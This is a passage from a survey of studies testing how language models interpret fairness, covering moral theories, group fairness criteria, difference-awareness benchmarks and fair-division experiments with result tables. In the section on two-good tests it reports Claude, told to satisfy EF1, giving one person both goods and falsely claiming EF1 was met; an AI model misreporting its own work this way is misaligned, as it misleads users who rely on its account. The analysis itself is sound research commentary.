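|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 2 27B | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| QwQ 32B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Models that described a theory correctly did not always apply it correctly, and vice versa. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described Rawls's theory correctly but then made proposals that weren't specifically Rawlsian. Gemma 2 27B described Nozick's theory poorly but applied it correctly. The two smallest models mixed the theories up. Qwen 2.5 7B attributed Rawls's difference principle to Nozick, and Llama 3.1 8B attributed maximin to him.

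Asghari and Biały credited only QwQ, a model trained to reason at length before answering, with reflecting on its own answer. Its response first suggested that Nozick might want equal opportunities for all shapes. The response then made roughly the correction a good tutor would have made, noting that his theory concerns holdings and transactions rather than equality of opportunity, and ended with a condition about just acquisition and voluntary transfer.

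The grades are subjective because Asghari and Biały used their own understanding of the theories as the standard. They also admit that a conversational answer can seem more thoughtful than a list of bullet points. Llama 3.1 8B received a passing grade for applying Rawls even though it reversed the case, treating the shapes with fewer angles as the disadvantaged ones and giving them priority. That grade makes sense only if it was given for applying the right principle to the wrong facts. Qwen 2.5 7B made the same mistake, and the cause may be Edwin Abbott's novel *Flatland*, in which polygons gain status as they gain sides. If so, the scenario was less new to the models than it seemed.

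The philosophers' names are a bigger problem, because the word "Rawls" makes phrases about veils of ignorance more likely whatever the question is. Asghari and Biały concede that a name could trigger plausible text, though they doubt that this explains QwQ's answers. A stricter test would describe each principle without naming its author. The study used one scenario and fourteen sets of grades, so it supports only the conclusion that some models of 2024 could keep two named conceptions of justice apart in an unfamiliar case and others could not. The small models' failures are no guide to current models, which are far more capable.

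### Statistical criteria in the prompt

Group criteria allow a sharper test because a tester can calculate whether the decisions meet them. In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024) had models use short written records to predict facts about people, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or was a good credit risk. They tried four ways of bringing the predictions closer to demographic parity between men and women.

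Only two of the four methods depend on what an instruction means. In one, a model wrote a fairness instruction, received the resulting scores, and tried again over 100 rounds. In the other, a model made predictions for a batch of people, compared the rates for men and women, and changed borderline predictions. Of the remaining two, one adjusted the numbers that represent the prompt inside the network, and the other varied how many of the worked examples had positive answers. Both can change the selection rates of a model that has no concept of demographic parity.

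Cherepanova and colleagues report that their methods improved demographic parity while keeping overall performance high. In one instruction they print, they asked the model to give men and women the positive label "with equal probability". The model then predicted a high income for 23% of the women and 35% of the men, a ratio of 0.66, where 1 would be parity. The researchers looked for prompts that no other prompt beat on parity without being less accurate, or on accuracy without being further from parity. But they compared the prompts' parity scores on the same records they used for the final evaluation, which tends to overstate how well the selected prompts do on parity.

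They also measured whether error rates were equal, but designed their prompts to improve demographic parity. Improving parity will probably make error rates somewhat less equal, because no useful instrument can satisfy both criteria when base rates differ.

Chhikara and colleagues named several criteria in the prompt, including demographic parity and equalized odds (equal error rates). They also addressed a defect of earlier experiments, in which the model was given one applicant at a time. Such a model has no record of how many men and women it has already selected, so it may fail to satisfy a group criterion even if it interprets the criterion correctly. Atwood and colleagues, whom they cite, found instructions to meet such criteria largely ineffective and gave this as a reason. Chhikara and colleagues therefore gave models whole batches of people, shuffled the order several times and combined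 the resulting predictions by vote. They report substantial improvements in fairness on three datasets.

Their score for group fairness can't show which criterion a model followed. It counts a batch as fair if the two groups' rates of positive decisions differ by no more than 20 percentage points, whichever criterion the prompt named. This is a loose form of demographic parity. In the earlier example of reoffending, the perfect instrument would fail because it flags 50% of one group and 20% of the other, while the instrument that flags 40% of each would pass despite its unequal error rates. A model told to equalise error rates could therefore raise its score by ignoring the instruction and evening up the rates of positive decisions.

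*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) describes a method in which the model only supplies predictions, and a separate algorithm adjusts them to fit whichever fairness criterion the user has chosen. This may well be the better way to satisfy a particular criterion in practice, but it provides no evidence about how the model interprets the criterion's name.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of naming one criterion rather than another. A tester could do so by giving a model the same batch of records under several instructions: one that doesn't mention fairness, one that only says to be fair, and one for each of the three criteria. She would then score every set of decisions on all three criteria and on accuracy. The groups would need different base rates, and the model would need access to them, since it can't deliberately equalise error rates without some estimate of who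 will reoffend. In the example above, an instruction to satisfy demographic parity might produce 40 flags in each group of 100, and an instruction to equalise error rates might produce 50 and 32. If the model flagged 40 in each group under both instructions, it would have treated both as instructions to flag equal numbers.

Any such test needs a fixed population, a fixed decision and known groups. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that a general-purpose model has none of these. The same model drafts emails, evaluates résumés and answers general questions for people all over the world, and fairness requires different things in different settings. They also argue that such a model can't be made fair by hiding people's characteristics from it, because ordinary text is full of them. In their example, Alice had an easy time in South America because she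 grew up in Portugal, and deleting "Portugal" would also delete the reason the trip was easy.

They dispute that a model can be certified as fair in general, but a tester can still set up a narrow task like predicting reoffending. Still, their argument makes it unlikely that a model uses any of these criteria as its general conception of fairness. The freelancers, for example, want to know what is fair, and their question involves no demographic groups or predictions.

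### When identical treatment is the wrong answer

A model might respond to every mention of fairness by treating everyone identically, and most tests would not reveal this. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 sets of test questions about fairness and found that 32 were based on the idea that a fair model ignores group differences. The researchers built a set that also penalises a model for ignoring differences that matter.

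The benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of each set, the right answer singles out a group, and in the other half it treats the groups the same. Four sets are descriptive, so their answers depend on facts. One of these concerns American law, which lets a synagogue restrict some jobs to Jews. The other four are normative, so their answers depend on a stated value. In the set on affirmative action, for example, the right answer is to make a greater effort to recruit black management analysts, because the job pays well and black Americans are underrepresented in it. For ticket agents, a lower-paid job in which neither black nor white Americans are especially underrepresented, the right answer is that neither group needs a greater effort.

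Wang and colleagues score models on difference awareness and contextual awareness. Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for a distinction between groups that the model answers with the right group. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the total of those answers and the cases where the model singled out a group when it shouldn't have. Random guessing scores one third on both. A model that always picked the disadvantaged group would get a perfect 1 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness, so neither score means much without the other.

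The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1 on older fairness tests but seldom reached 0.75 on the new ones. A score of 0.75 can reflect both treating groups the same when they should be treated differently and picking the wrong group. Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, therefore isn't quite right to explain it as treating groups the same in a quarter of the cases where they should be treated differently. More capable models did better on contextual awareness but no better on difference awareness.

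Wang and colleagues added instructions meant to reduce bias, such as a request to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes. Difference awareness fell in nearly every instance, especially on the normative questions. Some factual answers also changed. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer, after the instruction, that neither sex was. These models seem to have interpreted "unbiased" as an instruction to make no distinctions, even when the question was only about employment figures.

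Wang and colleagues then tried the opposite, writing three prompts that explained fairness or equity as more than identical treatment. One used the definition of equity from a US executive order. Difference awareness rose on the normative questions, but contextual awareness generally fell. The models became more likely to single out a group whether or not the case called for it. Someone who understood the definition would have distinguished the management analysts from the ticket agents.

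Low scores on the normative questions may not show a lack of ability. A person who thinks that fairness forbids hiring efforts aimed at one race will answer "neither group" every time, even if they understand what the rival view requires. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people with other values may prefer other questions. Without a definition in the prompt, the affirmative-action set is better evidence of which conception a model uses than of which ones it can tell apart.

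Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, came closer to testing ability on its own. They argue that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They gave ten models the four normative sets, with several kinds of prompt. One prompt defined Rawls's liberty principle and difference principle. Another gave the same definitions but made the model choose "liberty" or "difference" before answering. In a further experiment, they replaced the model's choice with either the right label or the wrong one. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, on affirmative action.

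| Prompt | Correct when groups should differ | Correct when groups should be the same | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 77% | 44% | 60% |
| Definitions supplied | 83% | 42% | 63% |
| Model chooses a principle first | 90% | 14% | 52% |
| Right principle supplied | 92% | 80% | 86% |
| Wrong principle supplied | 42% | 12% | 27% |

The middle column can be calculated from the other two, since each half has 1,000 questions. Giving the model definitions alone barely changed its results. Making it choose a principle improved its difference awareness, the score Zhang and colleagues emphasise, but made it do worse on the other half of the questions. The model chose "difference" for 97% of the questions, though it was the right choice for only half. Seven smaller models also chose it for at least 97%. On the questions about cultural appropriation, GPT-5.6 Luna chose it for only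 11%.

When the researchers supplied the right principle, accuracy rose to 86%. The model could therefore apply a named principle fairly well but was poor at recognising which one a case called for. The label reveals much of the answer, because "liberty" always goes with the answer that treats the groups the same. With "difference", the model still had to work out which group to favour, and it usually did.

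The labels may explain some of the poor recognition. Rawls's liberty principle concerns equal basic liberties, such as freedom of speech. Zhang and colleagues use it to stand for treating groups identically, and a model that applied the principle as Rawls defined it might well miss the connection. The labels also hardly mattered in the two sets about stereotypes and offensive remarks. GPT-5.6 Luna got 69% of the questions about remarks right with the correct principle and 68% with the wrong one. The task in those questions is to pick the more harmful of two remarks, and neither principle has an obvious bearing on that.

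GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, fits the theory of Zhang and colleagues better. Given only the question, it favoured the underrepresented group in 12% of the affirmative-action cases that called for it, and it got nearly all the cases that called for equal treatment right. This is close to what we would expect from a model that equates fairness with identical treatment. When it chose a principle first, its accuracy rose to 79% on the affirmative-action cases, fell to 63% on the equal-treatment cases, and rose from 55% to 71% overall. It could therefore tell the cases apart to some extent, but the question alone did not bring this out. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the same procedure mostly replaced one overused answer with another.

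### Questionnaires that divide fairness in two

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is a psychological survey in which people rate moral statements. Its original version gave a single score for fairness. The revised version separates two of the rival conceptions, with one score for equality and another for proportionality, which here means reward according to contribution. The two freelancers would probably get different results.

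A model's ratings of the statements measure how much it agrees with each conception of fairness, but a model can agree with a statement that it can't apply. The higher score therefore doesn't establish which conception the model uses. High scores on both scales could come from a model that blends equality and proportionality, one that switches between them, or one that agrees with whatever it reads.

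Ren and colleagues object to self-rating questionnaires for models in general, because users rarely ask a model to rate itself and because models trained to follow instructions often refuse, replying that as an AI they have no such traits. So the researchers turned each statement into a request for advice, let the model answer freely, and had GPT-4 Turbo score how far the answer leaned towards yes. They give an example in which a model's rating and its advice disagreed, but one example doesn't establish how often this happens. Their method also relies on GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, whose relative scores matched human judgments in 80% of the cases they checked.

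Psychologists combine answers to several statements into one score, such as one for equality, because people who agree with one of the statements tend to agree with the others. This pattern may not hold for a model, whose answers may depend more on wording or on what its developers trained it to avoid. Ren and colleagues did find that two questionnaires with different statements, designed to measure the same five values, gave similar profiles when they used the advice format. A tester would have to show the same for equality and proportionality before treating them as two scores.

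She could also turn the statements into cases. For example, she could replace the claim that people who do more of the work should earn more with a question about the freelancers' $9,000, which the model would have to answer with a figure.

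## Inferring the conception from how a model divides goods

A tester can also ask a model for the fairest division of some goods without defining "fair". She tells the model how much each person values the goods, then checks which formal criteria its answer satisfies. Over many cases in which the criteria favor different divisions, the answers may indicate which conception of fairness the model uses.

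This method doesn't require the model to describe fairness, but its results depend on what the model can work out. Someone who wants to leave three people equally satisfied may miss the division that does so and settle for one that is easier to find. Hosseini and Khanna used the method on four models from 2024, and *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) used it on three of the same four. Both studies found that the models often favoured a large total over an even spread, but their results for envy differed greatly.

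### What models produce when asked to be fair

Hosseini and Khanna borrowed ten cases from a questionnaire study by the economists Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe (2007) to compare the models' answers with people's. Each case has two or three people and three to six goods, and three of the cases add a little money. The goods are indivisible, but whoever divides them may throw some away. In two cases the person dividing the goods is also a recipient, which raises a separate question about first-person judgments. The researchers gave each case 100 times to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and asked for the division the model considered fairest. The models could answer freely, and a second prompt asked for the chosen division in a standard format.

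In one case, three people, whom we can call Ana, Ben and Cleo, value four goods like this:

| | Good A | Good B | Good C | Good D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 48 | 4 | 3 | 45 |
| Ben | 25 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Cleo | 2 | 1 | 45 | 52 |

The next table gives people's four most common answers, with the shares in the order Ana, Ben, Cleo. The last column lists the models that gave that answer more often than any other answer.

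| Division | Value to each | Criteria satisfied | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D; A and B; C | 45, 45, 45 | EQ | 32.6% | None |
| A; B and C; D | 48, 60, 52 | EF, maximin | 28.1% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (57%), GPT-4o (43%) |
| A; C; D | 48, 40, 52 | EF | 18.4% | Gemini 1.5 Pro (29%) |
| A; B; C and D | 48, 20, 97 | Social welfare | 7.9% | Llama 3 70B (69%) |

All three people are worse off in the first row than in the second, yet the first row was the most common human answer. Those who chose it apparently thought equal satisfaction was worth a loss to everyone. Only one of the models' 400 answers to this case, from GPT-4o, was the equal division.

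The table below shows the percentage of answers across all ten cases that satisfied each criterion. A division is Pareto optimal if nobody can gain without someone else losing, which is a weaker test of efficiency than having the highest total. One division can satisfy several criteria, so the rows add up to more than 100%.

| | EQ | EF | Maximin | Social welfare | Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
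| People | 30.7% | 43.8% | 34.4% | 12.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 40.9% | 33.3% | 24.3% | 68.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7% | 51.1% | 24.1% | 17.0% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.5% | 25.8% | 13.6% | 36.2% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9% | 38.6% | 14.4% | 16.8% | 39.7% |

People and models differ most clearly in equitability. The models produced few equitable divisions, and most of those also satisfied another criterion, such as envy-freeness. But the table can't show that people or models prefer envy-freeness to equitability, because there are more envy-free divisions to choose from. The case with six goods has 28 envy-free divisions and only one that leaves everyone equally satisfied.

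The models didn't simply maximise the total either. In one case, two people each have a good they value at nearly 50, and a third good is worth 5 to both of them. Giving the third good to one would make the other envious, so 70% of human respondents threw it away, and the models usually did the same.

The models rarely chose equality even when money made it easier to reach. In one case, giving each of three people one good leaves two of them with 45 and the other with 40, with 5 units of money left to hand out. Giving all the money to the person with 40 makes everyone equal and wastes nothing. In the questionnaire, 55% of people chose this division, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's answers, 2% of Gemini's and none of the other two models'.

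The human figures may overstate the difference somewhat, because people answered all ten cases in one sitting, while the models saw each case separately. In four of the ten cases, the equal division gives everyone exactly 45, so a person who noticed this once could look for it again.

A model may also use a conception of fairness that the list of criteria leaves out. Hosseini and Khanna wrote a case in which two people both value one good at 60 and another at 40, and have 50 units of money to share. If each takes one good, giving 15 to the person with the more valuable good and 35 to the other leaves them with 75 each. Every model except GPT-4o split the money 25 to 25, which leaves them with 85 and 65. This counts as a failure of equitability, but many people think of equal shares as equal amounts of money, which none of the listed criteria measures.

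Cookson and colleagues tested far more cases, tens of thousands, which they generated at random. Their program gives each good a market value, then draws each person's scores around those values. People therefore roughly agree about which goods are worth having, but their total scores differ. In the standard version, with five people and 15 goods, one person's scores might add up to 450 and another's to 1,050. The models had to give out every good.

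With that many goods, few divisions satisfy a criterion exactly, so the researchers measured how close each one came. Suppose Ana values her own share at 20, and values Ben's at 50 once his best good is removed. She has 40% of what EF1 requires, and the whole division gets the score of whoever fares worst in such comparisons. For social welfare, the score is the total satisfaction as a percentage of the highest possible total. These are the averages:

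| | EF1 | EF | PROP | Maximin share | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 13% | 20% | 33% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 15% | 22% | 35% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 8% | 12% | 18% | 94% |
| Standard algorithm | 100% | 67% | 81% | 99% | 86% |

An EF1 figure of 35% doesn't mean that 35% of the divisions satisfied EF1. The standard algorithm, which the fair division website Spliddit uses, picks the division that maximizes the product of everyone's satisfaction. That product is zero if anyone gets nothing, so the algorithm tends to spread the goods out. Its divisions provably satisfy EF1.

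The welfare figures are weak evidence on their own, because a rough calculation suggests that handing out the goods at random would reach about three quarters of the maximum in the standard version. Varying the gap between people's overall scores gives better evidence. As the gap widened, the algorithm's divisions stayed free of serious envy but lost more and more welfare, while the models' welfare stayed high and their EF1 scores fell quickly.

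Cookson and colleagues conclude that models asked to be fair put efficiency first. But a model could read the scores as needs or as pleasures, as with the numbers in Bar-Hillel's grapefruit experiments. If it reads them as needs, giving most of the goods to the highest scorer may be its idea of fairness.

The models also behaved differently when there were exactly as many goods as people. With five goods for five people, they tended to give everyone one good, which always satisfies EF1, even if this lowered the total. With ten goods, their EF1 scores dropped steeply and their welfare scores rose, and adding more goods after that made little difference. They may have been following a rule of one good each, which doesn't determine who gets any goods left over. That looks more like switching between two rules than applying a single conception, since it is hard to see why five extra goods should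 make envy matter less.

The low EF1 scores depend partly on the generated data. Cookson and colleagues also tested the models on 4,835 real cases from Spliddit, where each person divides 1,000 points among the goods. The models came considerably closer to EF1 on these cases than on the generated ones, and they still did better when the comparison was limited to generated cases in which everyone had the same total.

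### Choosing from a menu

Hosseini and Khanna also let the models pick the fairest division from a list. They used five cases, including the one with Ana, Ben and Cleo, and took most of the options from people's most common answers. Each option listed only the goods each person would receive, so the model still had to add up their values.

GPT-4o now chose the equal division more than 60% of the time in every case, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it more than 70% of the time in every case but one. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, both models chose it more than 80% of the time, though they had almost never produced it themselves. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B still chose the equal division less than 2% of the time, and Gemini most often chose the division with the highest total in all five cases.

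The researchers then offered the models five unequal divisions. In a case with three people and four goods, GPT-4o chose the least unequal division 89% of the time and Claude 73%. Gemini chose the most unequal division 93% of the time and Llama 73%.

Another experiment counts against the explanation that GPT-4o and Claude had an egalitarian conception all along but could not find the equal division unaided. That explanation is natural because there are 256 ways to give each of four goods to one of three people or throw it away, and a menu reduces them to five. In the experiment, the models saw a worked example that listed the possible fair divisions of a smaller case, then were asked to produce their own. In a case where the equal division was also the maximin one, Claude produced it 44% of the time and GPT-4o 28%. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, where equality and maximin conflict, Claude never produced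 the equal division and GPT-4o did so 3% of the time. Claude's most common answer was again the division worth 48, 60 and 52.

So the two models looked egalitarian when they compared finished options, and closer to maximin or envy-freeness when they built a division after seeing an example. Even with the example, they had to search for a division themselves, so inability to find an equal one remains a partial explanation. But a list may also change the standard a model applies, because three equal totals are easy to notice when the options are side by side.

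The models' choices also depended on how the menu was worded. When the researchers added a note to each option listing the criteria it satisfied, Llama's top choice changed to the equal division in four of the five cases, and the other three models moved towards maximin in two or three cases each. Hosseini and Khanna suspect that words such as "equitable" and "maximin" drew the models to those options. If so, those choices are poor evidence of any conception of fairness, since a model could make them without comparing the shares.

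### Changing the instruction

The tester can also check whether the word "fair" has any effect. Hosseini and Khanna replaced the request for the fairest division with a request for one that was "acceptable by all", for the most desirable one, or just for "an allocation". With each wording, the models turned to maximising total welfare. Asking for the fairest division therefore made them less likely to do this, though it rarely led them to equality.

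Giving the models a persona, by telling them that they cared about a particular criterion, had less effect. With a persona that cared about giving everyone the same satisfaction, GPT-4o produced the equal division in about 17% of its answers, and the other models produced it much less often. GPT-4o and Claude followed personas that cared about envy or the worst-off person more often, but still less than half the time. But when the persona cared about total welfare, all four models maximised it in at least 96% of their answers in the case with the lamp, the rug and the clock.

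Cookson and colleagues gave the models three instructions:

- **Fair**: divide the goods fairly, with no definition.
- **EF1 as fairness**: satisfy EF1, which the prompt introduces as a fairness criterion and defines mathematically.
- **EF1 as mathematics**: solve a combinatorial problem whose solutions are the EF1 divisions, with no mention of fairness or of dividing goods.

All three models came closer to EF1 when the prompt defined fairness as EF1 than when they were only told to be fair. The models' scores still fell as the gap between people's overall scores widened. When the problem was purely mathematical, with no people or goods, the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini no longer fell, but Claude's still did, so it apparently kept favouring a high total.

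The researchers recommend giving a model the formula without mentioning fairness, because this stops it from mixing the criterion with "its own prior notions of fairness". If they are right, the model given the second instruction partly followed some other idea it associated with the word "fair", even though it had a definition of EF1.

The experiment can't establish that the word "fair" was responsible, because the mathematical version also removed the people, the goods and the task of sharing them out. A model may have learned from auctions and budgets to give things to whoever values them most, and a story about people and goods could trigger that habit without the word. *Don't Try This at Home* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah), apparently an earlier version of the study, includes an EF1 prompt that begins by asking the model to "fairly allocate" the objects and then defines EF1. Deleting "fairly"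 and the later mentions of fairness from this prompt, while keeping the people and objects, would isolate the word's effect. Adding "the result should be fair" to the mathematical problem would test whether the word has an effect without the people and objects.

Claude's results also fit poorly with the paper's explanation. If prior notions of fairness caused the decline in EF1 scores, removing fairness from the prompt should have helped Claude too, but it did not. Either Claude recognised the problem in its new form, or something else caused the decline.

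### Inability or preference

The best way to tell whether a model can't find a division or doesn't favour it is to ask for that division outright. Hosseini and Khanna told the models to find the division in which everyone places the same value on their own share and, separately, the one with the highest total value. Each cell below gives the success rate for equality first, then the success rate for the total.

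| | Two people, three goods | Three people, four goods | Three people, three goods and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16%, 88% | 13%, 39% | 37%, 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12%, 100% | 6%, 96% | 2%, 98% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1%, 99% | 0%, 77% | 7%, 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1%, 99% | 2%, 96% | 1%, 34% |

Gemini found the equal division in about 1% of its attempts when asked only to find it. It would therefore seldom have produced that division when asked to be fair, even if it understood fairness solely as equality. So the low rates of equitable answers are weak evidence that these models rejected equality. Maximising the total is much easier, because a model can take the goods one at a time and give each to whoever values it most. To equalise the totals, it has to keep track of everyone's total and revise earlier choices.

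This problem is worse in the study by Cookson and colleagues, who told the models to reply only with a list matching each good to a person, without reasoning. The models of 2024 did most of their multi-step arithmetic by writing it out. A model that can't do so can still go down a list of 15 goods and pick the highest scorer for each one, but it has nowhere to add up and compare five people's shares. We would expect a model that can't do these sums to produce a high total and a lot of envy, whatever it counts as fair.

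Even listing the scores by good rather than by person changed the results, although the information is the same. The study's introduction and fifth section contradict each other about the effect. According to the introduction, listing by good made Claude and Gemini slightly fairer and GPT-4o slightly less fair. According to the fifth section, it lowered the EF1 scores of Claude and Gemini and hardly affected GPT-4o. The introduction's sentence also appears, almost unchanged, in the introduction to the paper's earlier version, where it matches the detailed results. It was therefore probably left over from that version, and the fifth section is the better guide to the published experiment.

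The two sets of results may have the same cause. Listing the scores by good makes each good's highest scorer easier to spot. In the earlier version, each score was an independent random number from 0 to 10, so giving every good to its highest scorer usually spread the goods around. In the published version, some people have higher scores for nearly everything, so doing the same gives those people most of the goods. In both versions, Claude and Gemini reached higher totals with the new layout, so some of their welfare shortfall under the old layout came from failing to find the best division, not from sacrificing welfare for fairness.

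To remove almost all the arithmetic, Cookson and colleagues used just two people and two goods in a test in the earlier version. Suppose Ana, who comes first in the prompt, scores both goods at 1, and Ben scores both at some higher number. EF1 requires giving each person one good, but giving Ben both produces the highest total. They ran each case 50 times. The table shows how often the models gave each person one good, first when asked to be fair and then when told to satisfy EF1.

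| Ben's score for each good | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| 2 | 90%, 96% | 22%, 76% | 0%, 94% |
| 5 | 68%, 94% | 0%, 10% | 0%, 2% |
| 10 | 16%, 88% | 0%, 14% | 0%, 8% |

These figures are much better evidence of a preference, because dividing two goods between two people requires no search. When asked to be fair, GPT-4o moved away from equal shares gradually as Ben's scores rose, while Claude and Gemini did so almost at once. GPT-4o also followed the EF1 instruction, but Claude and Gemini did so only when the scores were close.

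Cookson and colleagues asked Claude to explain its answer in the case where Ben's scores are 10. Although the prompt demanded EF1, Claude gave Ben both goods and wrongly argued that this satisfied EF1. It did the same on several repetitions. In a larger case with three people and 15 goods, where an EF1 division with a high total exists, Claude found one and justified it with only small errors. The researchers infer that Claude understood EF1 but rejected divisions with a low total.

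The larger case makes it unlikely that Claude lacked the concept of EF1. The claim that Claude "refused" to apply it is harder to justify, because a model that knowingly prioritized the total could have said that satisfying EF1 would lower the total too much. Claude instead claimed to have satisfied EF1. It may have produced the division out of habit and then written a justification, in which case the division is evidence of the habit but not of whether Claude would consider the result fair on reflection.

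Other results from the same test don't fit any of the criteria. Gemini always gave Ana and Ben one good each when Ana's scores were 2 and Ben's were 1, but never when the scores were swapped. Claude gave one each 92% of the time when Ana's scores were 3 and Ben's were 2, and 12% of the time when they were swapped. Nobody thinks that coming first in a prompt gives a person a claim to a good. Claude also gave one each 98% of the time when the scores were 6 and 10, but only 20% of the time when they were 3 and 4, where the gap is smaller in both absolute and relative terms. A tester who looked only at cases where Ana's scores were 1 would have concluded that Claude maximises the total.

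### A procedure that could explain both studies

The two studies seem to conflict over envy. In Hosseini and Khanna's study, 51% of Claude's answers were envy-free, but in the generated cases its divisions averaged only 15% of what envy-freeness requires. The first figure counts exact successes and the second averages how close each division came, but that difference can't fully explain such a wide gap.

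The required answer format probably explains some of the difference between the two studies. Hosseini and Khanna repeated their ten cases with a single prompt that required an immediate answer in a fixed format. The most common answer changed in three cases for GPT-4o, five for Llama, six for Gemini and seven for Claude. In several cases, models became more likely to give each good to the person who valued it most, as the models in Cookson and colleagues' study did. The new answers weren't stable, however. In the case with six goods, Gemini gave the same envy-free division 99 times out of 100, but only 7 times after the researchers shuffled the order of the goods.

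The rest may come from applying the same simple procedure to different data. Hosseini and Khanna report that the models' explanations often describe handing out goods one by one to people who value them highly. In the questionnaire cases, each person's values add up to 100, and people often want different things. The procedure then tends to give each person a favourite, so there is little envy. In the generated cases, people want the same goods and some have higher scores for nearly everything, so the procedure leaves others with very little. A model could follow this procedure in both studies without aiming at envy-freeness in the first or efficiency in the second.

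One of Hosseini and Khanna's experiments supports this, though they interpret it differently. In one of the original cases, 77% of Claude's answers gave the first two people their favourite goods and the third person the remaining two. The three people valued their shares at 47, 48 and 43, and nobody was envious. The researchers then changed the values so that the same division was far less equal, at 60, 75 and 35, and Claude chose it 86% of the time. They also list this result as envy-free, but by their figures the third person values the second person's good at 45, more than their own share, and so envies them. No division of those goods is envy-free unless everyone gets nothing. Claude usually chose the same division whether or not it avoided envy, which suggests that it was following a procedure and that envy-freeness was a side effect.

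Cookson and colleagues expected any pattern that several models share to last, because developers train their models on much the same text. Some of the results above make that doubtful. GPT-4o differed sharply from Claude and Gemini when there were only two goods, and Hosseini and Khanna found that GPT-4 Turbo, an older model from the same developer, maximised the total significantly more often than GPT-4o did. Developers have since replaced all of these models with far more capable ones. Many of the new models reason at length before answering and can write a program to list all 256 ways of dividing four goods among three people. A tester could let a current model do that for Ana, Ben and Cleo, check that it can identify the equal division on request, and then ask for the fairest one. If the model still chose the division that gives them 48, 60 and 52, the tester could no longer explain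 the choice by its inability to find the equal one.

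## Checking whether the conception changes with the question

Suppose a current model could find the equal division but always called the one worth 48, 60 and 52 the fairest. The tester would know only how it answers one question. A model with a single conception of fairness and a model that switches between several could both give that answer a hundred times, because repeating a prompt doesn't change the context. To detect switching, the tester has to change the context but keep the people, the goods and the shares the same.

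The question is the easiest thing to change. A tester could describe four pirates sharing a treasure and put the model in the place of one who values the whole treasure at $240, their own share at $65, and the other shares at $80, $50 and $45. The tester could then ask whether the $65 share is acceptable, whether it is fair, or whether the model would swap it for another. The share is proportional because it is worth more than an equal share of $60, but it is not envy-free because this pirate values another share at $80. A model that accepts the $65 share and then asks to swap may have switched from proportionality to envy-freeness. Or it may have judged the share by proportionality throughout, and asked to swap only because $80 is more than $65.

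### Five versions of the pirate question

Han and colleagues put models in the pirate's position. They took their cases and human data from *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2025), in which 150 people in the United States and Canada each judged ten divisions. Every division involved four pirates and ten items, with each pirate's value for each item drawn at random from $1 to $50. Han and colleagues matched each person with a run of each model that answered the same ten questions in the same order and could see its own earlier answers, which produced 1,500 responses per model.

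In one prompt, the pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy worth $43 and a jacket worth $30, for a total of $73. An equal share would be $59, so the pirate's share is proportional. It is impossible to tell whether the pirate should envy anyone, because the prompt doesn't specify how the others split the remaining items, which are worth $163 to the pirate. If they split them fairly evenly, nobody has more than $73 worth. If one of them has the diamond, the radio and the stone bust, that share is worth $101 to the pirate.

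The researchers used seven kinds of allocation. The two extremes gave the pirate either just less than the maximin share or at least half the treasure. The others satisfied envy-freeness, proportionality, EF1, the maximin share or PROP1, a weak form of proportionality under which one more item would bring a share up to a quarter of the total. To keep the kinds distinct, they chose maximin-share and PROP1 cases in which the pirate got less than a quarter, and EF1 cases in which the pirate envied someone.

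They also varied what the pirate could see and which question they asked. The pirate saw either one share or all four, and in some versions also learned how much each of the others valued their own share and the pirate's. They asked either "Do you find your share acceptable?" or whether the pirate would keep the share or swap with someone, and they counted keeping it as accepting it. Each person answered only one of the five versions.

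### What people and models accepted

The table gives the percentage of shares that people and models accepted, averaged over the versions that included each kind.

| | EF | PROP | Maximin share | PROP1 | EF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 66% | 46% | 48% | 39% |
| Phi-4 14B | 97% | 64% | 19% | 21% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 41% | 12% | 15% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 7% | 9% | 15% |
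| DeepSeek-70B | 82% | 58% | 42% | 42% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 53% | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 48% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 47% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4% |

(For DeepSeek-R1, another table in the paper has figures about one percentage point higher.)

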